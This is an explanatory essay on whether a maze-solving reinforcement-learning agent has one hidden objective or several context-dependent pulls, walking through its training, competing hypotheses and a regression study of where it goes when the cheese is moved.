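# One hidden objective or several situational motivations in maze-solving agents

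## The maze agent, its training and the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make the actions that led to reward more likely. An agent that earns nearly all the available reward in training may still behave unexpectedly when its environment changes.

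One small, well-documented case is a neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes. During training, a piece of cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze, and by the end the mouse reached it in almost every episode. Researchers then put the cheese elsewhere, without changing the network. The mouse went to the cheese in some of the new mazes but headed for the top-right in others.

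Such an agent may have a unitary objective, meaning one fixed aim that, correctly stated, would explain its choices in every maze. Or training may have given it several learned pulls, one towards cheese, another towards the top-right, and perhaps more, each stronger in some mazes than in others. Shard theory, an informal body of work, calls these contextual influences shards. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the main study of the network, favours the view that the agent has several context-dependent goals. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how the agent was trained and what its training could and could not teach it.

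### The mazes and the network

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They started from Maze, a game in Procgen, which is a suite of simple video games in which a program generates new levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the original game, in which a mouse must find the only piece of cheese in a maze of 3×3 to 25×25 squares. Kruskal's algorithm lays out the corridors, connecting all the open squares without loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two. Smaller mazes sit inside a 25×25 grid, with solid wall filling the rest.

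The original game puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues, following an idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, confined it to the top-right. In the simplest version, it was always in the corner itself. They also trained a series of networks, placing the cheese for the n-th network on a random open square in the top-right n×n region. Mini and colleagues count fifteen of these networks, while Langosco and colleagues' plot of the series runs to a region of size 16, but the discrepancy doesn't matter here. Most later work concerns the fifth network, whose cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5×5.

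The agent received a reward of +10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million moves, and used proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that improves an agent through many small, deliberately limited adjustments. The algorithm multiplied future reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so cheese t steps away was worth 10 × 0.999^t, or about 9.8 at twenty steps and 9.5 at fifty.

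At every step the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the entire maze and returns a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The agent's move is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The mapping from images to probabilities is the agent's policy, and the network that computes it is a policy network.

The network has no memory and takes only the current image as input, so identical images always produce identical action probabilities. If the mouse turns towards the cheese in one maze and away from it in another, the cause must be either something visible in the image or chance in sampling the action. Earlier events in the episode can matter only if they affect the current image, for example by changing the mouse's position.

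The network has 3.5 million parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Fifteen of its layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across a grid of numbers and computes a new number at each position from the numbers nearby. Each filter produces its own grid, called a channel. The numbers in a channel are called activations and, unlike parameters, they change with each new image. The layer where Mini and colleagues did most of their work is about halfway through the network and has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in total. The channels keep the rough layout of the image, so an activation in the upper left of a channel corresponds to the upper-left part of the maze. This correspondence makes it feasible to look inside the network for a representation of where the cheese is, and to alter that representation.

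A second output, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses that estimate to adjust the policy, but the critic does not pick moves. Whether the agent has one objective or several is a question about the policy.

### A small maze in words

The training distribution is the range of situations from which training drew its examples. For the fifth network, that means mazes of any size in the range with cheese in the top-right 5×5, and the agent is off distribution when it faces anything else. Here only the location of the cheese is new, while the walls, the image format and the mouse are as before. The mouse can still solve mazes even when it walks confidently to the wrong place.

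In a hypothetical maze seven squares wide and seven high, the mouse starts in the bottom-left square and can only go up. After two steps it comes to a fork. One corridor continues up for four squares to the top edge and then runs right for six squares, ending in the top-right square. The other goes right for four squares, down for two and left for two, ending at the cheese on the bottom row. The remaining squares are walls and dead ends.

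The decision square is the fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner diverge. Moves before it don't reveal which destination the mouse is heading for, because both require the same moves. Some mazes have no decision square. If the cheese had been in the top corridor, for example, a mouse heading for the corner would have reached it even without any interest in cheese.

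From the decision square, the cheese has a path distance of eight steps along the corridors. Its straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is about 2.8 squares, since it is two columns and two rows away (√(2² + 2²)). The top-right square is ten steps away by path and about 7.2 squares away in a straight line. The cheese is therefore only slightly closer than the top-right square by path, but much closer in a straight line. The two measures often disagree like this in winding mazes, which is useful because reward in training depended on the number of steps and not on straight-line distance.

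### Why the reward left the goal open

A proxy is an outcome that coincided with the rewarded one during training but may not do so elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues class the proxy here, the top-right region, as a location proxy because it is a place.

The problem was known in theory before anyone trained the mouse. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, an agent following the instruction "reach a door" earns the same reward as one following "reach something red". The two instructions lead to different behavior when the doors are blue and the red objects are not doors, but the training record gives no reason to expect one over the other.

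The match is just as exact for the first network in the series. The cheese always lay in the corner square, so a policy that ran to the corner and a policy that ran to the cheese made the same moves and collected the same reward. The fifth network was trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. A mouse that went to the extreme corner and stopped there would have missed the cheese whenever it lay a few squares off, and training would have corrected this, so the network had to respond to the cheese to some extent. But the reward could not determine how the network should respond to cheese outside the top-right 5×5, because no training maze contained any. A policy of always going to the cheese earned full reward, and so did a policy of going to the cheese if it was in the top-right and otherwise going to the top-right anyway. The same is true of any number of intermediate rules under which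 cheese attracts the mouse less the further it is from the corner.

Training also penalized nearly correct behavior only slightly. If the mouse had habitually run to the corner first and then doubled back for the cheese, wasting eight steps, the discount of 0.999 per step would have reduced its 10-point reward by less than 0.08 points.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) puts this reasoning into mathematical form. Its environments include a maze with cheese that is usually in a corner. In the paper, a maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such mazes never provide a training signal against fully pursuing the proxy. Suppose that a small share α of the training mazes are distinguishing, and that rewards are scaled so that the total in any maze is between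 0 and 1. A policy that fully pursues the proxy in every maze loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best achievable reward. If α is no greater than ε, the proxy-following policy is within that margin, and training may end on it.

If a share β of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than C in reward on each by following the proxy, its average loss exceeds β × C. When β is near 1, that can be most of the reward. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, meaning their built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

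In practice, those leanings determine whether an agent learns the proxy or the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the proxy when the proxy rests on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback along the way. The maze result is easy to explain this way after the fact, since the top-right is always in the same part of a large maze, whereas the cheese is a speck two or three pixels wide that moves from one maze to the next. But Langosco and colleagues themselves found it somewhat surprising that an agent kept using location as a proxy even after they made the proxy imperfect by enlarging the region.

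### Misgeneralized goals and mesa-objectives

An agent that fails off distribution may stop functioning, as when a mouse in a maze bumps into walls, or it may competently pursue something its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues regard the second failure as generally more dangerous, since an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach very bad outcomes.

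They also offer a formal test, which computes how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing one of a list of candidate reward functions, and how probable the path would be if it came from a "device", a fixed table of reactions with no goal. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and the first probability is higher on average. The test worked as intended in a bare 20×20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading directly to the goal's *old* position came from an agent, compared with about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route.

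Langosco and colleagues did not apply this calculation to the maze networks, and they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Even if it could be done, it would not show whether a single objective produced the mouse's behavior across mazes. In the grid version, each candidate reward function rewards reaching one particular square, so a mouse that headed for the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next would look goal-directed both times, with a different square as its goal.

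The technical term for a single hidden objective is a mesa-objective, which is an objective that a trained system itself pursues, as distinct from the reward on which it was trained. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system has a mesa-objective only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and selects among them by some explicit criterion. A looser notion, the behavioural objective, is whatever the system appears from outside to be optimizing. This notion is so broad that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective of sorts, to behave like a bottle cap, though nothing inside it optimizes anything.

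The mouse therefore need not have a mesa-objective, since a learned system may rely on heuristics that involve no search, and its competent travel to the top-right does not prove that it has one. Langosco and colleagues likewise present their results as a demonstration of goal misgeneralization, not of mesa-optimization. They propose "navigate to the upper right corner" as a plausible behavioural objective but allow that other objectives might explain the same behaviour.

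### What the 2023 study set out to learn

Mini and colleagues used the fifth network as it had already been trained. They chose it because it misgeneralizes, because it is large enough to be hard for people to understand, and because the behavior of a mouse in a maze is easy to follow. They first show four mazes with the cheese outside the region where it was placed during training. In two of them the network ignores the cheese and goes to the top-right corner, and in the other two it goes to the cheese. In some other mazes it reaches neither, which suggests that "cheese or corner" may be an incomplete list of possibilities.

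They first asked whether features of the maze predict which way the mouse will turn at the decision square, or whether the choice looks like chance. They also asked whether identifiable parts of the network represent a goal, and whether changing the activations there would redirect the mouse without retraining. A positive answer to either question would be informative, but wouldn't by itself settle whether the agent has one objective or several motivations. A single objective can also produce different choices in different mazes if it involves trade-offs, and a network with a single objective might also keep track of the cheese.

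This result dates from October 2023 and concerns one network, tiny by current standards, in one game. Work on how maze agents generalize their goals has continued in other settings. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses 8×8 mazes in which the target is an object of fixed shape and colour, sometimes alongside a decoy of another kind. Reaching the target gives a reward of +1 and every other move gives −0.1, so a wasted step loses a tenth of the target's reward. For the mouse, the loss was only about a thousandth, so training put little pressure on it to learn exact path lengths.

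## What a single hidden objective predicts and what situational influences predict

The maze agent's training fits several accounts of what it learned, and these accounts predict different behavior when the cheese is outside the top-right of the maze. The ideas of a hidden objective and of situational pulls come from separate bodies of writing, each with its own definitions. Neither idea was developed for this agent, so applying them takes some work.

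### Search under an internal objective

Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" only for systems that search for whatever scores high on an explicitly represented objective. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings for ones that earn more reward. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. The term describes the algorithm that the whole network runs, not a smaller agent inside it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this definition of optimization very mechanistic and granted that other people define it differently.

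In the maze, a mesa-optimizer would consider candidate routes, score where each one leads, and take the first step of the best one. Some networks do search. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its computation. Hubinger and colleagues think training could in principle produce something similar without anyone intending it.

Once training ends, the reward no longer affects what the network does. A mesa-optimizer then chooses according to its mesa-objective, so it should keep pursuing that objective off distribution, even where doing so earns no reward. A mouse whose mesa-objective was to reach the top-right would go there competently wherever the cheese was. This prediction depends on the objective being coherent, meaning that it ranks outcomes in a stable way. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough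 structure for that, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Influences that reinforcement leaves behind

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory as an account of human values. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which defines shards as contextually activated influences on decision-making formed by reinforcement events. In its example, a person sees a friend smile and the brain's reward centre responds. A process called credit assignment then identifies and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the thought of telling a joke. This forms a shard that favours friendly plans in suitable situations.

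*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning in general. Reward makes the computations that were active shortly before it more likely to run again on similar inputs. Udell's example is a baby who gets a lollipop into his mouth by luck and afterwards reaches for bright red discs. The simplest shards amount to a trigger and a fixed response, while large ones may contain a model of the world and plan with it. Because reward is imprecise in which computations it strengthens, Udell expects simple agents to pick up every proxy that they can represent and that led to a little extra reward. He contrasts this with the view that a single proxy becomes the learned value.

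For the mouse, the cheese and the top-right were both present whenever reward arrived, so training should have strengthened a pull towards each. Peli Grietzer, who did a follow-up statistical analysis of the network with Turner's help, notes that in nearly all training mazes with a decision square, that square lay inside the top-right 5×5 region. So when the mouse had to turn off for the cheese, the cheese was almost always close to both the mouse and the top-right corner. If the network generalized from those moves, cheese should attract the mouse less as its distance from the mouse or from the corner grows. Grietzer's impression was that distance along the corridors and straight-line distance both affect the mouse's choices.

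Shard theory is far from established. Udell calls it a research program that probably won't succeed, and concedes that it has no good explanation for why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age. The theory also doesn't specify how strongly cheese should attract the mouse at a given distance, so researchers have to measure that.

### Four hypotheses about the mouse

At least four hypotheses about the maze agent are worth distinguishing, and three of them involve a single utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent that maximizes it picks whatever leads to the highest number. Discussions of the agent often present only two options, a utility function or shards.

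Under the one-proxy hypothesis, the mouse pursues the top-right region and does not value cheese. It gets the cheese only when the cheese lies on its way, or when a random draw sends it down the wrong corridor.

Under the fixed-values hypothesis, the mouse values both the cheese and the corner. It gives each the same value in every maze, then discounts that value by the number of steps needed to reach the cheese or corner.

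Under the elaborate-utility hypothesis, the mouse also has one utility function, but the value of the cheese depends on where it is. For example, cheese near the top-right might be worth more than cheese in the bottom-left.

Under the contextual-influences hypothesis, the mouse is separately drawn to cheese, the top-right and perhaps other things, and what it currently sees determines how strongly it is drawn to each.

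A mouse attracted to both the cheese and the corner could still have a single objective. Suppose it scores every outcome as A × (cheese reached) + B × (corner reached), where A and B never change. Every outcome gets one number, so the mouse has one ranking of outcomes and one objective. Udell describes shards as what utility functions look like in agents too limited to store a complete ranking of possible worlds, with each shard standing for one term. He writes that if the shards negotiated perfectly with one another, the agent would behave much like the maximizer of a single blended utility function. The important question is therefore whether the mouse's weights stay fixed and, if not, what they vary with.

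### The test for fixed values

The fixed-values hypothesis is precise enough to test with a little algebra. Let c be the path distance from the mouse to the cheese and t the path distance to the top-right corner. Let Vc and Vt be the values of the two, and let g, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which value shrinks per step. If the mouse can collect only one of them, it should take the cheese when

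g^c × Vc > g^t × Vt.

Dividing both sides by g^t × Vc gives g^(c − t) > Vt/Vc. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

t − c > ln(Vt/Vc) / ln(1/g).

The right-hand side is the same in every maze, so the cheese must be nearer than the corner by more than a fixed number of steps. Only the difference between the two path distances matters.

If g = 0.9, Vc = 10 and Vt = 15, the threshold is 0.405/0.105, or about 3.85. Steps are whole numbers, so the mouse chooses the cheese only if it is at least four steps nearer than the corner. In the small seven-by-seven maze described earlier, the cheese is eight steps from the decision square and the corner is ten. The discounted values are 4.3 for the cheese and 5.2 for the corner, so the mouse goes to the corner. If a longer corridor put the corner twelve steps away, the values would be 4.30 and 4.24, and the mouse would slightly prefer the cheese.

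A different discount or different values would change the threshold, but there would still be only one. With the training discount of 0.999 and the same two values, the cheese would have to be about 405 steps nearer, which no 25×25 maze allows. A mouse with that discount would choose differently from maze to maze only if it valued the two almost equally. If the corner were worth 1% more than the cheese, for example, the threshold would be about ten steps. This doesn't rule out a single hidden objective, because the trained network may not have the training algorithm's discount.

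The inequality does not include straight-line distance. Grietzer illustrates this with two mazes that have the same path distances but different straight-line distances. An agent with fixed values should favour the cheese almost equally in both. Because the mouse draws its moves at random, the prediction is about the probability of taking the cheese. This randomness might blur the threshold, especially where the two discounted values are close, but the probability would still depend only on path distances.

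The preference also can't reverse as the mouse approaches the decision square. At the start of the small maze, two steps before the fork, the distances are ten and twelve and the discounted values are 3.5 and 4.2. Both values are 0.81 times what they will be at the fork, so the corner leads by the same ratio. In general, s steps before the fork, both sides of the inequality have an extra factor of g^s, which cancels.

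Assuming that the mouse can collect only one of the two is a simplification. Reaching the cheese ends the episode but reaching the corner does not, so a mouse that took this into account could visit the corner and then walk back for the cheese, taking 2t + c steps in all. It should go straight to the cheese only if g^c × Vc × (1 − g^(2t)) > g^t × Vt. The choice now depends on t itself as well as on the difference t − c, but the factor g^s still cancels and straight-line distance still doesn't appear.

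### When the cheese's position affects its value

A second maze shows what the elaborate-utility hypothesis adds. From the same fork, the corridor to the right now runs six squares and then up two, ending at the cheese. The cheese is now two squares below the top-right corner, with a wall between them, whereas in the first maze the straight-line distance between them was about 7.2 squares. The corner is still ten steps from the fork and the cheese eight, so a mouse with fixed values makes the same choice in both mazes.

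Suppose instead that cheese is worth 8 at its position in the first maze and 16 at its position in the second. The corner is worth 15 but is two steps further away, which discounts its value to 15 × 0.81, or about 12.2. The mouse therefore goes to the corner in the first maze and to the cheese in the second. One function assigned both values to the cheese, so the mouse still has a single objective. Valuing the same cheese differently in different positions isn't irrational either, since people pay more for the same house in a better neighbourhood.

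The difficulty is writing the function down. Grietzer and Turner suspect that an accurate one would have to combine maze properties so strangely that it would look gerrymandered, and that a description in terms of shards would be shorter. But they also propose a fairly simple utility function that might work. On each turn, the mouse receives value inverse to its distance from the top-right corner, plus a constant amount if it shares a square with the cheese. The mouse discounts the future, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

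If distance is measured in a straight line, a mouse 7.2 squares from the top-right would collect about 0.14 per turn, compared with 0.5 at two squares. The mouse would then lose less on a detour to cheese near the corner than on an equally long detour to cheese far away, so cheese near the corner would appear more attractive even though its value never changed. Grietzer and Turner doubt that such models will hold up in a numerical comparison but think they are worth a fair try. Until someone makes that comparison, we can't conclude that the weights vary with context just because cheese attracts the mouse more near the top-right.

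### Pulls whose strength varies

A simple way to write the contextual-influences hypothesis is to give each possible move a score:

score(a, s) = Σ wᵢ(s) × pᵢ(a, s).

Here a is a move and s is everything visible in the image, including the mouse's position. pᵢ(a, s) is 1 if a is the next step towards the outcome that influence i favours, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ(s) is the strength of that influence in s. The probability of each move is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

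At the fork in both small mazes, right leads to the cheese and up leads to the corner, so moving right scores w(cheese) and moving up scores w(corner). Ignoring the other moves, the probability of turning towards the cheese is 1/(1 + e^(w(corner) − w(cheese))). For illustration, suppose the corner's weight is always 2 and the cheese's weight is 8 − 0.4c − 0.6r, or zero if that is negative, where r is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner.

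In the first maze, the cheese's weight is 8 − 3.2 − 4.3, or about 0.5, and the mouse turns towards the cheese 18% of the time. In the second maze, the weight is 3.6, and the mouse turns towards the cheese 83% of the time. The path distances are identical, so fixed values cannot produce the change. The elaborate utility function can, and it gave the same pattern in the same two mazes. Grietzer's regressions found that straight-line distance helps predict the mouse's behavior, which is evidence against simple fixed values but is consistent with both the elaborate utility function and situational influences.

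The predictions of fixed values and contextual influences differ most in mazes very unlike the training ones. In a full-size maze with a fork in the lower left, the cheese might be two steps from the fork and the top-right corner fifty. The fixed values used earlier make the cheese worth 8.1 to the mouse and the corner less than 0.1, so they predict that it takes the cheese. Under the contextual formula, r is about 30, the cheese's weight is zero, and the mouse takes the cheese only 12% of the time. A commenter on *Contra Strong Coherence* says more generally that maximizing a simple unitary utility function and following contextually activated heuristics lead to quite different predictions, especially in the extremes.

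### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if it continues to prefer its plan while carrying it out, provided it learns nothing new. The maze is convenient for testing this because the network sees the whole maze from the start. Discounting by a constant factor per step is dynamically consistent because the factor g^s cancels when plans are compared.

If the discount rate isn't constant, an agent's preference between two goals can reverse as it approaches them. Suppose a goal with value V is worth V/(1 + d) from d steps away. The cheese has value 10 and is one step from the fork, while the corner has value 15 and is three steps from it. Ten steps before the fork, the cheese is worth 0.83 and the corner 1.07, so the agent prefers the corner. At the fork, the cheese is worth 5 and the corner 3.75, so it prefers the cheese. A reversal would therefore be evidence against a constant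 discount rate, but not necessarily against fixed values.

However, a reversal before the fork would leave no trace in the mouse's path, so its moves after the fork are more informative. If the mouse has fixed values and a constant discount rate, each step towards the corner takes it one step closer to the corner and one step further from the cheese. This strengthens its reason for going to the corner, so it should turn back only through an unlikely draw.

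A mouse with contextual influences might turn back. Suppose the pull of the cheese depends on its straight-line distance from the mouse, and the corridor to the corner bends past the cheese with only a wall between them. As the mouse nears the cheese along this corridor, the pull grows even though the path back to the cheese is getting longer. If the mouse turns round, its straight-line distance from the cheese increases and the pull weakens again. Because the network has no memory, it could send the mouse back and forth until a random draw broke the pattern.

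A mouse can choose different goals from different squares and still be consistent. If someone places the fixed-values mouse one step into the cheese corridor of the first small maze, the cheese is seven steps away and the corner is eleven. The mouse goes to the cheese, which it values at 4.78 against 4.71 for the corner. From the fork, it would have chosen the corner. These choices are compatible because a mouse following its own preference from the fork would never have entered that corridor. Showing inconsistency requires a route on which the mouse's preferred moves lead it to a square where it prefers to turn back.

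Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the network is systematically inconsistent. They note that statistics from decision squares can't settle this, because the question concerns several positions in one maze. Plots of the network's action probabilities at every square are more relevant evidence.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The most serious objection to this comparison is that every policy maximizes some utility function. Hubinger and colleagues construct one that awards 1 if the system takes the actions it in fact takes and 0 otherwise. For the mouse, this could be an enormous table that lists every possible image and awards a point for the move the network makes in response. Even a mouse that shuttled back and forth forever would maximize such a function. No behavioural experiment could therefore show that the mouse has no utility function.

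That is correct, but such a table doesn't help predict what the mouse will do, because a researcher would have to run the network on a new maze to fill in the rows for it. Hubinger and colleagues call such an objective neither interesting nor useful. The simple fixed-values rule has only one number, the threshold. A researcher could estimate it from a hundred mazes and use it to predict the mouse's preferred turn in every other maze. The contextual formula needs several numbers, which are worth having only if they noticeably improve predictions for mazes that the researcher didn't use to choose them.

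This way of judging descriptions resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. As *Decomposing Agency: Capabilities Without Desires* summarizes it, we regard something as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. Grietzer and Turner take a similar position on the maze network. They think it clear that no reasonable utility function describes the network perfectly, and they ask which description gives the best systematic approximation.

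The same standard applies to shard theory. If the weights in the contextual formula can be any function of the image, the formula can reproduce any behaviour and so, like the table, predicts nothing. It makes predictions only once someone restricts the weights, for instance by requiring the weight on the cheese to grow as the maze becomes more like the situations in which training rewarded the mouse. A fair comparison would fit each description to one set of mazes and test its predictions on another.

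### Acting on consequences without one fixed objective

Turner argues that an agent made of shards can be very good at making decisions based on modelled consequences without running a fairly crisp search to optimize an objective that stays fixed across situations. In his view, an agent can look ahead without having one objective, and shards need not be blind reflexes, though people sometimes assume otherwise. He makes this argument in a discussion below Grietzer's analysis, where a reader had argued that the cheese-seeking description would prove the better one as agents became more capable.

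The mouse could predict that turning right leads to the cheese in eight steps and act on that prediction, while giving the cheese a different weight in each maze. Its skill at finding routes is therefore weak evidence for a single objective. Conversely, a network might pursue one fixed objective through rules of thumb rather than such predictions.

Turner doubts that the maze network searches, because search seems to him very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. This is an informed impression rather than a result. He also says he sometimes doesn't know what internal structure people mean when they call an agent utility-theoretic, and offers to consider the predictions of any specific proposal.

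### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The table gives each hypothesis in the form described above, with a constant discount rate for the fixed values. The predictions concern the mouse's usual behaviour, since any single move may be due to chance.

| Observation | One proxy goal | Two fixed values | One elaborate utility function | Contextual influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at the fork when path distances stay the same but straight-line distances change | Corner both times | Same choice both times | Choice may change | Choice may change |
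| Choice when the cheese is very near the mouse and the corner is far from both | Corner | Cheese, unless the corner is worth vastly more | Depends on the value of cheese in that position | Corner, if the cheese's pull is weak far from the top-right |
| Turning back towards the cheese after setting off for the corner | Not expected | Not expected | Not expected if the value of the cheese stays the same as the mouse moves | Possible, if the weights change as the mouse moves |

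## What the agent does when the cheese is moved, and which maze features predict it

One way to learn what the mouse does off distribution is to put it in a new maze and record its path, called a rollout. Rollouts are noisy because the mouse draws each move at random, and each covers only the squares the mouse visits. The team studying the fifth network therefore also drew pictures showing what the mouse would probably do from every square of a maze.

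### An arrow for every square

To draw one of these pictures, Mini and colleagues place the mouse on an open square, run the network on the resulting image and read off the five move probabilities. The probability of right minus that of left gives the horizontal component of an arrow, and the probability of up minus that of down gives the vertical component. If the network gives 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to staying put, the arrow has components 0.6 and −0.04 and points almost exactly right. They repeat this for every other open square.

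The network has no memory, so the arrow at each square is the same however the mouse got there. Following the arrows from the start gives the mouse's most likely route, and the other arrows show what it would do if unlikely moves took it off that route. A short arrow can mean either that the mouse would mostly stay put or that it is equally likely to go left and right.

In one maze plotted this way, the mouse goes to the cheese from nearby squares. From other squares it heads towards the top-right but stops short of the corner. An agent that puts fixed values on the cheese and the corner could produce this pattern, since discounting reduces the cheese's value least on nearby squares. Evidence against fixed values therefore has to come from comparing different mazes.

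### Detours taken and refused

The team published arrow plots for a handful of mazes, chosen because they were interesting and small enough to read. They acknowledged that this selection is skewed, since the mouse reaches the cheese in many test mazes. In one plot, the cheese is in the bottom-left, and a mouse only three squares above it heads for the top-right corner.

A single refusal can't rule out fixed values, even if it looks like strong evidence that cheese attracts the mouse less when it is far from the corner. The corner might be worth much more to the mouse than the cheese. An agent with fixed values takes the cheese when the cheese is nearer than the corner by more than some threshold, so one refusal shows only that the threshold is high. Contradicting fixed values requires another maze in which the mouse takes cheese that an agent with the same threshold would refuse.

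In the team's near-corner maze, the mouse leaves its route to the top-right for cheese four steps away, or about 2.8 squares in a straight line. In the near-start maze, the mouse ignores cheese two steps from its starting square in the bottom-left and goes to the top-right.

Let K be the threshold in steps, and let t and t′ be the path distances to the corner in the near-corner and near-start mazes. The mouse takes the cheese in the near-corner maze only if t − 4 > K, and refuses it in the near-start maze only if t′ − 2 < K. Both can be true only if the corner is at least three steps closer to the mouse in the near-start maze. But in that maze the mouse and the corner are at opposite ends, so the corner should be further away unless the near-start maze is much smaller. The team does not give the path distances to the corner.

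The conclusion is the same if the mouse expects to fetch the cheese and then continue to the corner for both rewards. Fetching cheese two steps away delays reaching the corner by four steps, while fetching cheese four steps away delays it by eight. A given delay also takes less value from a distant reward, because discounting has already reduced what that reward is worth. The detour the mouse refused was shorter and came when the corner was farther away, so it would have reduced the value of the corner reward less than the other detour.

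The researchers picked these two mazes by hand to illustrate an effect they had already seen in their statistics. The pair is a counterexample to the fixed-values rule, but measuring how often the rule fails requires many mazes that nobody selected for their results.

### Stopping short of the corner

Neither a cheese goal nor a top-right goal explains all the behavior in the plots. In one maze, the mouse settles on the right-hand side, far below the top-right 5×5 region. The researchers had expected to find these two goals and at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. After finding the same behavior in several mazes, they concluded that the agent has more than two goals.

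That conclusion goes somewhat further than the observation supports. They do not say what the additional goals are, and the mouse may stop at a square without having been pursuing it. It may stop where two opposing pulls balance, or where the network cannot find the way up. It may also have learned the location proxy imprecisely, as something like "well over to the right", which would not be an additional goal. The observation is still evidence against the agent always heading for either the cheese or the exact corner.

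The researchers recorded only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so in the statistics a mouse that settled halfway up the right-hand side counts as a failure, just like one that went to the corner.

### Ten thousand mazes

For the statistical analysis, Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random and recorded one rollout in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square, since the mouse has no choice to make there. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5, to test behavior outside the training region. This left 5,239 mazes, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

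This is enough to reject the one-proxy hypothesis, which holds that the mouse pursues the top-right corner and places no value on cheese. In every remaining maze, the mouse had to leave its route to the corner to get the cheese, and an agent that navigates this competently would not do so by accident in seven mazes out of ten.

The researchers then asked which maze features predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. After watching rollouts, they suspected that it does so more often when the cheese is close to the mouse and when either of them is close to the top-right. Distance could be measured along the path or in a straight line, and "the top-right" could mean a single square or the 5×5 region, which gave ten features in total. They added an eleventh, the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left of the full 25×25 image, in case the network relies on absolute position instead of locating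 the corner of each maze.

The researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A negative coefficient on a distance means the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as that distance grows. Their version penalizes large coefficients, which pushes those of unhelpful features towards zero. They fitted it to a random 80% of the mazes, measured its accuracy on the other 20%, and averaged that accuracy over many such splits.

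Always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese is right 71.4% of the time, so a useful feature has to beat that. Six of the eleven features did so on their own, all with negative coefficients. The table gives each feature's accuracy on its own, its coefficient in a regression on all six, and the coefficients for the three features that the researchers eventually kept.

| Feature | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all six | Coefficient with three |
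|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 | 77.5% | 0.282 | |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to decision square | 76.1% | 0.523 (sources disagree on the sign) | −0.516 |
| Path distance, cheese to decision square | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Path distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 | 73.5% | −0.003 | |
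| Path distance, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% | 1.142 | |
| Accuracy of the whole regression | | 84.1% | 82.4% |

The five features that failed on their own were the four distances from the decision square to the top-right, with accuracies of 70.8% to 71.2%, and the absolute position of the cheese, with 71.3%. The last result is only weak evidence that the network does not use absolute position, because the feature is a poor measure of closeness to the top-right. Cheese in the top-left and cheese well along the diagonal can be equally far from the bottom-left.

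The three-feature regression reduces the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the mouse's moves are partly random, so even a perfect description of its policy would sometimes predict the wrong outcome.

Mini and colleagues take this predictability as evidence that the network pursues context-dependent goals rather than choosing between goals at random. It is good evidence against random choice, but distances in the maze would also predict the behavior of an agent with fixed values. To separate the remaining hypotheses, we need to know which distances matter and whether straight-line distance still matters after controlling for path distance.

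### Reading the coefficients

The coefficients are hard to interpret because the published accounts do not give their unit. The unit can't be squares. If it were, a maze of ordinary size, with cheese ten squares from the corner and ten from the decision square by both measures, would have a score of 1.355 − 14.05 − 5.77 − 5.16, or about −23.6, and the predicted chance of getting the cheese would be practically zero.

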